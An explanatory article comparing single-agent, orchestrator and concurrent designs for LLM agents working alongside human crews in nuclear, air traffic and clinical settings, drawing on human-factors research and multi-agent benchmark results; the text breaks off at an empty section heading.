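# Teams of language-model agents and human operators in safety-critical work

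## Safety-critical operations, human teams and language-model agents

A safety-critical operation is work in which a mistake can kill people or wreck equipment, such as running a nuclear reactor, directing air traffic or treating emergency patients. Trained teams do this work under rules about who decides, who handles the controls and who checks. Engineers now propose to add agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to these teams. An LLM agent is a model run in a loop in which it reads information, reasons and calls software tools. An operator is the trained human responsible for running the system, such as a plant, airspace sector or hospital ward.

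Most systems in use give the operator one assistant, or one lead agent that delegates parts of the job to other agents the operator doesn't see. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) instead proposes an arrangement for a nuclear plant in which several agents work at the same time and share communication spaces with the operators while alarms and plant conditions change. It is a design study and reports no trial with a working crew. Whether agents would help such a crew depends first on how the crew already works.

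### How a control room crew divides the work

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* describes for the agency's inspectors how a typical reactor crew operates, though each plant has its own arrangements. The manual's example shift for a plant with one reactor has twelve people when the reactor is running or still hot.

| Role | Number | Main work |
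|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | 1 | Answers for the safe operation of the whole plant and declares emergencies |
| Unit supervisor | 1 | Commands the reactor unit and directs the operators at the panels |
| Shift technical advisor | 1 | Gives an independent assessment when conditions are abnormal |
| Unit operators | 2 | Work the controls on the main panels |
| Non-licensed operators | 6 | Inspect and run equipment outside the control room |
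| Fire brigade leader | 1 | Leads the fire brigade and advises the control room on a fire's effects |

The two unit operators divide their work so that one can keep watching the panels. This person, the "operator at the controls", also makes routine adjustments. Plants may restrict this operator's phone and internet use, and a colleague has to take over before the operator can leave the area. The other operator runs tests and does any other work that would distract the first.

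The technical advisor's post dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which the NRC wanted somebody on shift who knew reactor physics and thermodynamics. The advisor need not hold an operator's licence. Under an American operations guide, *Authority To Operate Equipment*, shift supervisors and technical advisors in the control room do not operate any plant equipment. An advisory LLM agent would resemble the technical advisor more than anyone else in the room. The accident also led to firmer rules on staffing numbers. According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, a record of the reforms, the Commission approved a rule on licensed staffing in April 1983. A site with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

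Hundreds of alarm tiles line the panels. When an unexpected alarm sounds, a unit operator silences it, reports it to the unit supervisor and takes any action that cannot wait. The operator then checks that no other alarm has come in at the same time, acknowledges the alarm and turns to the written response procedure, which includes checking other instruments to see whether the alarm is genuine. The second operator does most of this follow-up so that the first can keep watching the plant. After a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown), there may be so many alarms that the crew suspends the formal routine. The operators still acknowledge each alarm, but they call out only those that indicate a failing safety system or worsening plant conditions. Any software agent in the control room would have to be equally selective about what it reports.

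Operators follow written procedures for nearly everything complex or rare. The operator keeps the procedure in hand, circles each step before reading it and slashes the circle after completing it. Anything that changes the power of the reactor core needs the unit supervisor's approval and a check by another licensed operator, but an operator who sees the reactor in jeopardy is expected to trip it without asking anyone. Most people from outside the crew have to ask before they enter the control room, and the unit supervisor can send them out if they distract the operators.

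Air traffic controllers manage blocks of airspace called sectors and are legally responsible for keeping the aircraft in them apart. In many centres two controllers share a busy sector, with one talking to the pilots and the other coordinating with neighbouring sectors. Unlike a reactor crew, who can usually shut the reactor down when in trouble, controllers cannot stop the traffic, so late advice may be useless.

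### What happens inside an LLM agent

Suppose an operator types a question to an agent: is feedwater pump B available?

1. Software outside the model gathers text: the agent's standing instructions, the recent conversation, perhaps a summary of older messages, and the question. All of it has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once.
2. The model produces new text from this, piece by piece. Here it will probably produce a tool call, a structured request to read the pump's status.
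3. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the gathered text.
4. The model runs again on the longer text. It either makes another tool call or writes an answer.
5. The operator receives the answer, and the model stops.

The model does not run between calls. An agent that "monitors" alarms is a program that calls the model whenever an alarm changes, or at regular intervals. *Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026), which presents a design for air traffic control, notes that a bare model has no live link to a radar feed or a plant and no lasting memory of earlier conversations. Other software stores whatever the agent seems to remember and includes it in the model's input.

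The gathered text is a context snapshot that does not update while the model writes. A tool call can add a fresh reading of whatever the agent queried, but the rest of the snapshot is not refreshed. A short answer may take a few seconds, while one that needs a chain of tool calls or long reasoning can take minutes. Hildebrandt contrasts a plant signal read at 10:14:03 with an interpretation of a trend produced at 10:16:20, more than two minutes later, during which the plant has kept running. A human advisor can hear a new alarm while still thinking, but the agent cannot register one unless the software around it interrupts or restarts it.

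The output also varies, because a model usually picks each piece of text from a range of probable continuations. The same question can therefore produce a differently worded answer and occasionally a different conclusion. Some answers are wrong, and wrong answers can read as smoothly as right ones. Better models should make fewer such errors, but they do not remove the snapshot problem, which comes from how the software calls the model and has little to do with the model's capability.

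### Knowing what is going on, as a team

Researchers who study human work in complex systems use the term situation awareness for a person's grasp of a changing situation. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them next. In the simulated air traffic sector in Hildebrandt's design, for example, an aircraft turns left of its course because of weather. Perception is seeing the turn. Comprehension is recognizing that the aircraft's path now converges with another's, in airspace where the two must stay 5 nautical miles apart. Projection is estimating that they will come too close in four or five minutes. A controller or a piece of software can have the first level of awareness without the other two.

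A team can have situation awareness even when its members know different facts. The technical advisor and the operator at the controls attend to different things, as they should. But when one of them needs information the other has, it has to reach the one who needs it, and both have to know that it did.

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use the word grounding for the process by which speaker and listener come to a mutual belief that the listener has understood, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Silence is poor evidence, since the listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, so people ordinarily look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh" or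 a fitting reply. When exact wording matters, they look for more. In a set of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Control rooms have made that habit a rule. In the three-way communication that the NRC describes, the sender gives an order or a reading, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is correct. How much confirmation is needed depends on the purpose of the exchange, and a misheard valve number may do far more harm than a misheard casual remark. Typed chat, the usual medium for LLM agents, makes grounding harder because nobody can nod at the right moment to show they are following. An agent can also write "understood" regardless of what has happened to the message since it arrived. If the agent repeats the pump number and its status, the crew can check them.

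Objects can also hold understanding. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, made more than 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes one task, the approach to landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. As the aircraft slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings at speeds that depend on the aircraft's weight. About half an hour before landing, one pilot picks the printed card for the expected weight, props it where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. For a weight of 122,000 pounds, one marker goes to 227 knots, the slowest safe speed for manoeuvring before any panel is out. Later, when the needle nears that marker, the pilot flying calls for the first extension, so nobody has to recall a number. Hutchins concludes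 that the whole cockpit, people and instruments together, remembers the speeds, and that the markers do not improve the pilots' own memory.

This is a somewhat stylised account of a single cockpit task. Hildebrandt extends the idea to control rooms, where displays, logs, checklists and marked-up procedures serve as memory in the same sense. The extension seems fair. The circles and slashes in a nuclear procedure work much like speed bugs, since anyone who walks up can see which step the operator has reached. An agent's context snapshot, by contrast, is invisible, so nobody else can inspect the agent's share of the team's knowledge unless the designers display what it has read and when.

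### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked what happens to operators when machines take over most of their work. She begins with designers who think people are unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator is left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Monitoring an automated plant and taking over from the automation are both harder than they look. Manual skill fades without use, so even an experienced process operator who has spent years monitoring may overcorrect on taking over and make the plant oscillate around its target value. The takeover also requires more skill than usual, because something is probably already wrong with the plant. In addition, the operator lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to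 half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an emergency allows no such time. Monitoring is hard because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need manual intervention, may therefore require the most operator training.

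Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and aircraft. It only partly applies to LLM agents that just read plant data and give advice. These agents leave the controls with the operators, who therefore keep their manual skill. But diagnosis is also a skill, and Bainbridge warns that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. She also cites a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. Busy operators may instead stop checking and rely on the agents too much.

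Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), a group of human-factors and computing researchers, turned such worries into requirements. Their paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, lists what a machine must do to count as a member of a team. Three of these requirements, that the machine be observable, predictable and directable, have since become a common shorthand.

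- **Observable** means that its status, intentions and next actions are obvious to its teammates. The flight computers of airliners often failed here and left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.
- **Predictable** means that people can tell what it will do well enough to plan around it. There is a tension in this, because a system that keeps adapting to its user may become harder to anticipate.
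- **Directable** means that people can change its behaviour as conditions and priorities change, for example through policies that set limits on what it may do without any rewriting of its code.

An LLM agent has none of these properties by default. Operators cannot see the snapshot of information it is working from, its output varies from call to call, and a correction typed while it is writing does not reach it. Designers can supply much of what is missing by adding status displays, fixed rules on when an agent may speak, and a way to cancel an answer midway.

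In their 2004 paper, Klein and colleagues expected that future agents might at best join a team as a young child or a novice does, with a brittle and literal-minded grasp of language. Current models understand language far better than that, but the paper's requirement that a partner who drops out must signal it to the others still applies. Hildebrandt describes how an agent that has timed out or become very slow can still appear in a shared space as an available team member, so the others may take its silence for agreement.

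## One agent, an orchestrator with sub-agents, and several agents at once

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a prototype factory, with six production modules around a conveyor belt, that its builders ran with three different arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent had the tools for every module. In the second, a lead agent ran the conveyor and coordinated six agents, one for each module. The third had no lead agent. The agent for one module started production, and each agent could message only certain others. The single agent needed a much longer history and more tool calls per turn, because it had to reason about the whole factory in one context.

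A control room already has trained operators, and LLM agents can join them in three ways. In a single-agent design, one agent with one working context answers the operator. In an orchestrator design, a lead agent splits the work, calls sub-agents and returns a combined answer. In a concurrent design, several agents with separate contexts run at the same time and work with the humans as team members. The agents and humans communicate in a shared room, a communication space with defined members, memory, tools and message rules.

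| | Single-agent | Orchestrator | Concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the context? | The one agent | The lead agent holds the conversation; each sub-agent holds its own task | Each agent holds its own part, and none holds all of it |
| Who talks to the operator? | The one agent | The lead agent | Any agent that the room's rules allow |
| When does each agent run? | When the operator asks, or on a timer | Sub-agents run only when the lead agent calls them | Each has its own triggers, such as a message, an alarm or a timer |
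| Who allocates turns? | Operator and agent alternate | The lead agent | The room's rules, a coordinator or the operator |
| What stops if one agent fails? | All assistance | Everything if the lead agent fails, otherwise part of the answer | That agent's job, while the others continue |

The last row makes the concurrent design look sturdier than it may be, because some failures are hard to notice. In *Degradation and Recovery*, Michael Hildebrandt distinguishes between agents that report an error, agents that fall silent, and agents that keep writing but get worse. An operator will notice when a single agent doesn't answer a question, but a lead agent can write a smooth answer without a missing sub-agent's contribution. In a shared room, the operator will notice the loss of the agent that combines the others' findings, because the operator then has to combine them. If the agent that challenges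 the others drops out, everything seems to go on as before. If all the agents depend on one model, an outage of that model stops them all in any of the designs. Hildebrandt's final fallback, which he says must always be possible, is for the crew to do every task without AI.

### A formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

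S = (A, E, C, Ω)

- **A** is the set of agents. With one member it is a single-agent system, and with more it is a multi-agent system.
- **E** is the environment that the agents share. Here that would be the plant and its instruments.
- **C** is the communication topology, the list of which agents can exchange messages with which.
- **Ω** is the orchestration policy. It settles how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether a lead agent can overrule the others, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work ends.

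Each agent in turn has a reasoning policy (in practice the LLM), a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function π that maps its history h to its next action α. In this notation, step t of the agent's loop of tool calls and results is:

α(t) = π(h(t)),  o(t) = E(α(t)),  h(t+1) = h(t) ⊕ (α(t), o(t))

Here o is the observation the environment returns, such as a temperature reading, and ⊕ means "append". When the history outgrows the context window, the software truncates it.

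The three designs differ mainly in C and Ω. A single agent has no links. A lead agent with six sub-agents has six links, one to each. If all seven agents can message one another, there are 21. Kim and colleagues also define an "independent" topology, in which agents send results to an aggregator and never contact each other, and a "hybrid" topology, which has a lead agent's links plus some direct links between sub-agents. A shared room may resemble any of the connected versions, depending on its rules for who receives each message.

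For a control room, the formula leaves out the operator and any change in the plant that isn't a response to an agent's action. Leaving out the operator does little harm in an orchestrator design, where the operator can be the source of the task. In a concurrent design, the operator should be in C, with links to the agents, and Ω has to give the operator the final decision. The second omission is in o(t) = E(α(t)), where the environment produces an observation only in reply to an action. A reactor changes whether or not anyone queries it. This matters less for the benchmark tasks that Kim and colleagues had in mind, such as web research and software repair, where mostly little changes until the agent acts. Their "decentralized" agents also debate in successive rounds, so scores for that topology don't directly test agents that run on their own timers.

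### Hildebrandt's ten patterns

Hildebrandt's *Nuclear AI Wiki* (2026), a reference site compiled from six of his reports, classifies the possibilities more finely, using four dimensions: whether agents run in sequence or in parallel, whether they share a context, whether the human observes or takes part as a peer, and whether turn-taking is structured or free-form. *Multi-Agent Patterns* lists ten arrangements, numbered from 0. The right-hand column below, which is not Hildebrandt's, relates them to the three designs.

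| Pattern | How it works | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Role simulation | One model plays several roles | Single-agent |
| 1. Autonomous loop | One agent directs its own cycle of reading, reasoning and acting | Single-agent |
| 2. Sequential pipeline | Agents work in a fixed order, each on the previous one's output | Several agents, one at a time |
| 3. Orchestrator-worker | A central agent delegates to specialists | Orchestrator |
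| 4. Role-based crew | Named agents have set responsibilities | Depends on when they run |
| 5. Group chat | Agents hold an open discussion | Concurrent if they run at the same time |
| 6. Handoff | One agent passes control to another with the right expertise | Several agents, one at a time |
| 7. Assistant with heartbeat | Software calls one lasting agent at regular intervals as well as on request | Single-agent |
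| 8. Organisational hierarchy | Agents form layers of management | Orchestrator with more layers |
| 9. Shared room | Agents with separate contexts run at once, with the operator as a peer | Concurrent |

The patterns overlap. A role-based crew is defined by its jobs, a pipeline by the order of its steps and a hierarchy by its chain of command, so one system could be all three. The list is best read as a catalogue of familiar arrangements, several of which come from existing software packages. In the shared room, the operator is a "peer" only in conversation, joining the agents' exchanges directly but keeping final authority over decisions.

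### Arrangements that look alike

In role simulation, an operator asks one model to answer first as an instrument engineer and then as a sceptical reviewer. The same model writes both answers, and the engineer's text is already in its context when it writes the review. Kim and colleagues count an agent that reviews its own work as a single agent. In *Epistemic Independence*, Hildebrandt cites a 2024 experiment by Sreedhar and Chilton in which separate instances of a model were right 88% of the time, while one model playing all the roles was right only 50% of the time. According to *Report 2*, the task was reasoning that depends on personality, so the results are weak evidence about plant diagnosis. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?* (2024), the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg asked how a multi-agent system differs from one agent with several modes of operation. A reasonable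 test for separate agents is whether each has a history that the others can't read.

A group chat may pass that test and still not be a shared room, which needs rules on who is in it and who receives what, and a way for the operator to pause it. Discussion in a group chat is open, and nothing in the pattern keeps the agents' information separate or stops them from answering each other indefinitely, even with an operator in the chat.

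A hierarchy sets who commands whom, and several agents running at once can have one. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, treats control and information flow as separate dimensions, so a system can have a clear leader while members at the same level exchange messages directly. In a reactor crew, for example, the unit supervisor commands, but the two unit operators talk to each other. Similarly, a shared room can have a coordinating agent with authority over the rest without becoming an orchestrator design, provided that the human operator can still reach the other agents.

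An orchestrator whose sub-agents run in parallel is harder to tell from a concurrent design, because the sub-agents may have separate contexts and work at the same time. But the operator cannot address them, and they stop once they have returned their results to the lead agent. Running them in parallel saves time on a single answer, but none of them continues monitoring afterwards.

Hildebrandt's air traffic design has features of both an orchestrator with sub-agents and several agents at once. When an aircraft leaves its course, workflow software calls agents in sequence for weather, pilot intent, conflict detection and projection. The projection agents also run continuously, and in his example they flag the converging aircraft before the pilot asks to deviate. A supervisor agent reconciles the agents' outputs so that the controller receives one assessment. If one agent predicts a conflict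 in four minutes and another predicts that the conflict will resolve itself, the supervisor has them re-evaluate before anything reaches the controller.

Hildebrandt asks for nearly the reverse in the nuclear workroom. The coordinating agent must state disagreements openly, and operators should be able to ask what the agents disagree about. Both choices are defensible, since a controller with four minutes left may have no use for a debate, but reconciling the agents' views can also remove the doubt that a second opinion was meant to raise.

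### How common each design is

Most of the evidence here is informed judgement. Hildebrandt calls concurrent designs "substantially less common" than the other two. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from a company that sells the underlying models, says that single agents handle most business workflows well. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that orchestrated systems are in real use for claims processing, fraud detection, healthcare diagnostics and software engineering.

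In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents in fields including finance, healthcare and law. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the survey, 68% of the agents in production take at most 10 steps before a human has to intervene. This suggests a general preference for simple arrangements, although it measures how far developers let agents run alone, not how many agents they use.

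The factory's one-agent version is a clear example of a single-agent design. SEA-IT, an alarm dashboard for power-grid operators presented in Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026), may be another. It runs an AI model on local computers, but Choi's slides do not include the number of agents. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes EI2ROC, a system for remote mining operations centres that uses the orchestrator design. Staff talk to one agent, which routes work to specialist agents for equipment effectiveness, work cycles and production forecasts. Other agents clean and check the data before the specialists see it.

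Full examples of the concurrent design are scarce. *AgentRoom* (2026) lets software-writing agents work in the same files at once. Each agent can claim a file, leave notes for the others and see which files they have claimed. Its developers added this coordination after finding that two agents working in parallel overwrote each other's files and scored worse than a single agent. Closer to plant work, *Towards autonomous accelerator control at ALS* (Sulc, Kammering and Hellert, 2025) describes a prototype for a particle accelerator in California, in which specialised agents for different subsystems diagnosed and fixed basic operating problems. The conference abstract does not mention operators as team members. Hildebrandt has built a prototype with rooms for agents and people, which he compares to Microsoft Teams or Discord. None of the twelve existing agent-building frameworks he surveyed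 offered the complete shared-room pattern.

### One drifting temperature in three designs

Hildebrandt's *Scenario 2* starts with a temperature reading from a pressurized water reactor's Hot Leg A, a pipe that carries heated water from the reactor to a steam generator. The reading is 0.5°C above its expected value and climbing by 0.15°C an hour. If the other instruments look normal, either the sensor is drifting or the coolant is getting warmer. A crew that wrongly blames the sensor may ignore a developing fault, while trusting a drifting sensor may lead them to spend hours looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

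Hildebrandt compares only role simulation and a shared room. The comparison below adds an orchestrator and takes the agents' jobs from *Scenario 7*, in which a temperature channel fails. An instrument analyst examines the sensor and its calibration records. A process analyst uses the remaining instruments to follow the rest of the plant. A third agent tracks the technical specifications, the operating limits in the plant's licence. To keep the comparison fair, software triggers every design at 10:00, when the deviation reaches 0.5°C. The times and messages are illustrative.

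| Time | Operator sees: single agent | Operator sees: orchestrator | Operator sees: concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | A notice that the agent is working | A notice that the lead agent is working | Instrument analyst: slow drift since about 06:40, no sudden jump; calibration check under way |
| 10:02 | One answer: probably the sensor, with the readings and their times | The same notice | Process analyst: other readings steady at 10:01, but a real rise this small might not show in them |
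| 10:03 | Nothing new | One combined answer: probably the sensor | Specifications tracker: no limit reached; here is the one that applies if the crew declares the channel failed |
| 12:00, reading 0.8°C high | A new answer, if the operator asks or a timer calls the agent | A new combined answer, on the same condition | Instrument analyst: same rate of rise. Process analyst: still no matching change elsewhere |

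Early warning comes from the trigger, so it isn't a reason to use more agents. Without a trigger, every design would produce nothing until somebody noticed the reading and asked. The concurrent design does show the operator the process analyst's doubt as a separate message at 10:02, and the operator can question that agent directly. In the orchestrator design, a sub-agent may have raised the same doubt, but the operator sees it only if the lead agent keeps it in the combined answer. A single agent might mention it too, but it would have to raise the doubt while already writing that the sensor is probably at fault.

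With several agents at once, the operator has to read three messages instead of one, and has to combine them unless a coordinating agent does so. But while one agent works on a problem, another is still watching the rest of the system. *Scenario 7* is about attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on a failed instrument while other conditions change unwatched. If a pump began to lose pressure at 10:02, noticing it would be the process analyst's job. A single agent busy with the temperature would not get to the pump until its next call.

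Hildebrandt goes further, and his key finding from the scenario is that agents sharing a room but running on different underlying models produce genuinely independent assessments. He did not test this in an experiment, and *Report 4* describes all nine of his scenarios as thought experiments. The argument that one context cannot yield independent views is sound, but separate contexts and models make independence possible without guaranteeing it.

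### When several agents are worth the trouble

Hildebrandt's main argument for concurrent agents is that each can attend to a different task. One agent can watch for changes in alarms while another compares procedure steps with plant readings and a third follows what the operators say to each other. A reviewer can look for weak assumptions without having to produce the main answer. No single context has to hold everything, and a specialist can keep details out of the other agents' contexts until they matter. He also thinks that agents with set roles fit the way plants already organise their crews. The disadvantage is what he calls a coordination tax: more turns, summaries and tool calls, and more chances for agents to disagree or work from old information.

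His condition is that the work has "real separable structure". His examples are parallel streams of information, conflicting interpretations, specialised domains, adversarial review, and long monitoring jobs that benefit from a limited context. For a simple question and answer, he recommends one agent with good tools. A single agent is easier to validate and supervise because it has one voice and one stream of answers, but its context can overload and its blind spots may go unchallenged.

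Several of those examples would suit an orchestrator just as well, because a lead agent can call a specialist or a reviewer whenever it needs one. If a task has separable parts, that is a reason to use more than one agent, but it doesn't settle whether the agents should share a room with the crew. The stronger reasons for a room are that the work goes on for hours, so somebody must keep watching after the first answer, and that operators gain from questioning a specialist directly. Similarly, Hildebrandt says in *Single-Agent vs Multi-Agent* that an orchestrator is enough when a task divides cleanly, and reserves a multi-agent design for independent verification, genuine challenge, and events in which several specialists must assess a fast-changing situation at once.

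He also lists jobs for which several agents would be overkill, including shift-handover summaries, document searches and simple monitoring of a plant reading. By that standard, the drifting temperature hardly needs several agents. One agent on a timer could watch it, and at 0.15°C an hour the crew has time to call an instrument technician. Using more agents would be easier to justify if the crew were about to act on the diagnosis or if other readings started to move.

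Hildebrandt suggests running one agent in normal operation and several during transients, when plant conditions change quickly. This would spare the crew many messages in normal operation, but the extra agents would have to start while conditions were changing. He points out that an agent restarted after a failure has an empty context and must rebuild its picture of the plant. An agent started for the first time during a transient would have the same problem. For restarts, he proposes stored summaries of the plant's state and regular checkpoints. These should help here too, provided that the system keeps them up to date during normal operation.

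## What experiments show when one agent is replaced by several

So far the case for several agents has rested mostly on argument, but researchers can test part of it by giving the same task to one agent and to a team and comparing the scores. In the experiments below, agents answered questions, wrote software or worked through scripted scenarios, with no operator on shift. The results therefore concern how agents work with one another and bear only indirectly on how a crew would work with them.

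### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues made the most carefully controlled comparison. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with scored answers. Each model worked alone and in the four kinds of team defined in their notation above: lead agent, all-to-all messages, hybrid and independent. Anthropic retired one model before the last two benchmarks were run, so the total was 260 configurations.

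Prompts, tools and the total amount of reasoning stayed the same throughout. Reasoning averaged 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per trial, which a team had to divide among its members. Without that limit, a team could do better simply by reasoning more. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Highest change reported for a team | Lowest change reported for a team |
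|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, lead agent | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, all-to-all messages | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, all-to-all messages | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, lead agent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
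| PlanCraft (planning in a game) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Replacing one agent with several changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all teams and benchmarks, but the results varied widely. On Finance Agent, a team with a lead agent raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, a team of independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%.

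In records of individual runs, the difference seems to come from how well the task divides. A question about a merger splits into regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, and three agents can research these at the same time. In PlanCraft, the task is to make an object in the game Minecraft. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team under a lead agent assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed one. Messages about dividing the work then used up reasoning that the task needed.

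Much control room work probably resembles PlanCraft more than the merger question. Operators follow a written procedure in order, and each step depends on how the plant responded to the previous one. Diagnosing an odd reading is closer to the merger question, since different agents can examine different instruments.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict the success rate from features of the task, the LLM and the team. One part of it depends on the number of agents, n, and on P, the single agent's success rate on the same task, measured in standard deviations from the average. With everything else held fixed, this part is roughly

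(0.040 − 0.236 P) × log(1 + n)

Adding agents raises the predicted success rate when P is below 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17 and lowers it when P is above that. This threshold corresponds to a single-agent success rate of about 45%. More agents help less as the single agent gets better because there is less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The 45% figure deserves less weight than it tends to get. The 0.040 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossover could be well above or below 45%. The table also contains exceptions. Agents that could all message one another gained a little on Workbench, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and teams with a lead agent did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the saturation effect their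 most robust finding, which seems too strong. When they account for having only six benchmarks, they still find that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well, but the interaction between baseline and team size, from which the 45% comes, no longer holds up.

The model as a whole explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out data (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the LLM's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches an R² of 0.360. The full model is better at ranking arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing.

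Nobody would put an agent with a 45% success rate into a control room. Any agent good enough for safety-critical work would probably already be above the threshold, wherever it lies, and this evidence suggests that adding more agents would then do little for the accuracy of a single answer. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models start from higher baselines, which also suggests that extra agents would add little accuracy. The case for adding them would have to rest on benefits that these benchmarks don't measure, such as continuing to watch the plant after the first answer.

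### What "error amplification" measures

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a lead agent holds the amplification to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

The paper has two measures with similar names. The one that does compare failure rates is the task-level factor

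A(task) = E(team) / E(single), where E = 1 − success rate

Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for a team with a lead agent. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the trace-level factor, an estimate of how much extra computation coordination failures cause. They derive it from the tokens in each run's records, with the single agent set at 1.0. The factor has one value for each kind of team, which they apply to all six benchmarks, and on its own it does not significantly predict success in their model.

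In the independent teams, the aggregator joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. The 17.2 figure is therefore not evidence against having agents work separately and then comparing their answers.

The number of reasoning turns may matter more to operators. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a team with a lead agent 27.7, and a hybrid team 44.3. Some of a team's turns can run in parallel, but a lead agent has to wait for its sub-agents, and conditions in the plant keep changing while the team works.

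### Many unrelated jobs at once

Those benchmarks pose one problem at a time. On a hospital ward, small unrelated requests arrive together, and separate contexts might help there for another reason, by keeping the requests from interfering with each other. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with batches of 5 to 80 tasks. Each task was to find a research abstract, extract a field from a discharge note or calculate a dose. In one condition, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool and saw only that task.

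Averaged over four models of very different quality, the orchestrated design got 90.6% of tasks right in batches of 5, and the single agent got 73.1%. In batches of 80, the orchestrated design got 65.3% right and the single agent 16.6%. On the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, both designs started at 96%, but the orchestrated design stayed above 91% at every batch size while the single agent fell to 33.9%. By then the single agent was using 3.9 million tokens per batch, compared with 60,000 for the orchestrated design, because it carried the growing record of the whole batch.

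With 5 tasks, the orchestrated design using GPT-4.1-mini took about three times as long as the single agent (9,728 seconds against 3,258), and it was faster only under heavier loads. Both times would be too slow to help a patient in difficulty. Some of the collapse reflects the test's format, since on large batches the two weakest models often failed to return answers in the form the scoring program required.

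Klang and colleagues did not test a single agent that takes the tasks one by one and clears its context after each. Such an agent would also keep other tasks out of its context, just as the separate workers did, and the workers never communicated or depended on each other's results. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against putting 80 unrelated tasks into one context, but it is rather weak evidence for teamwork. It does support one argument for concurrent agents, which is that a context holding everything can overload.

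Results are more mixed when the agents have to combine their work on one patient. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a test on 2,400 real cases of abdominal disease, with separate agents for gathering information, interpreting it and making the diagnosis. Teams generally beat single agents, but a team built from the best component for each stage reached a diagnostic accuracy of only 67.7%, compared with 77.4% for a top team.

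Instructions can matter as much as the number of agents. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, a team of agents that looked for warning signs in written cases improved reliably only when its prompts followed clinical guidelines. With simpler prompts, it often did no better than a single model that had the guidelines. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark of clinical agents in which accuracy rose by 0.5% to 8.9%, which was not statistically significant. The agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long.

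### How teams of agents break down

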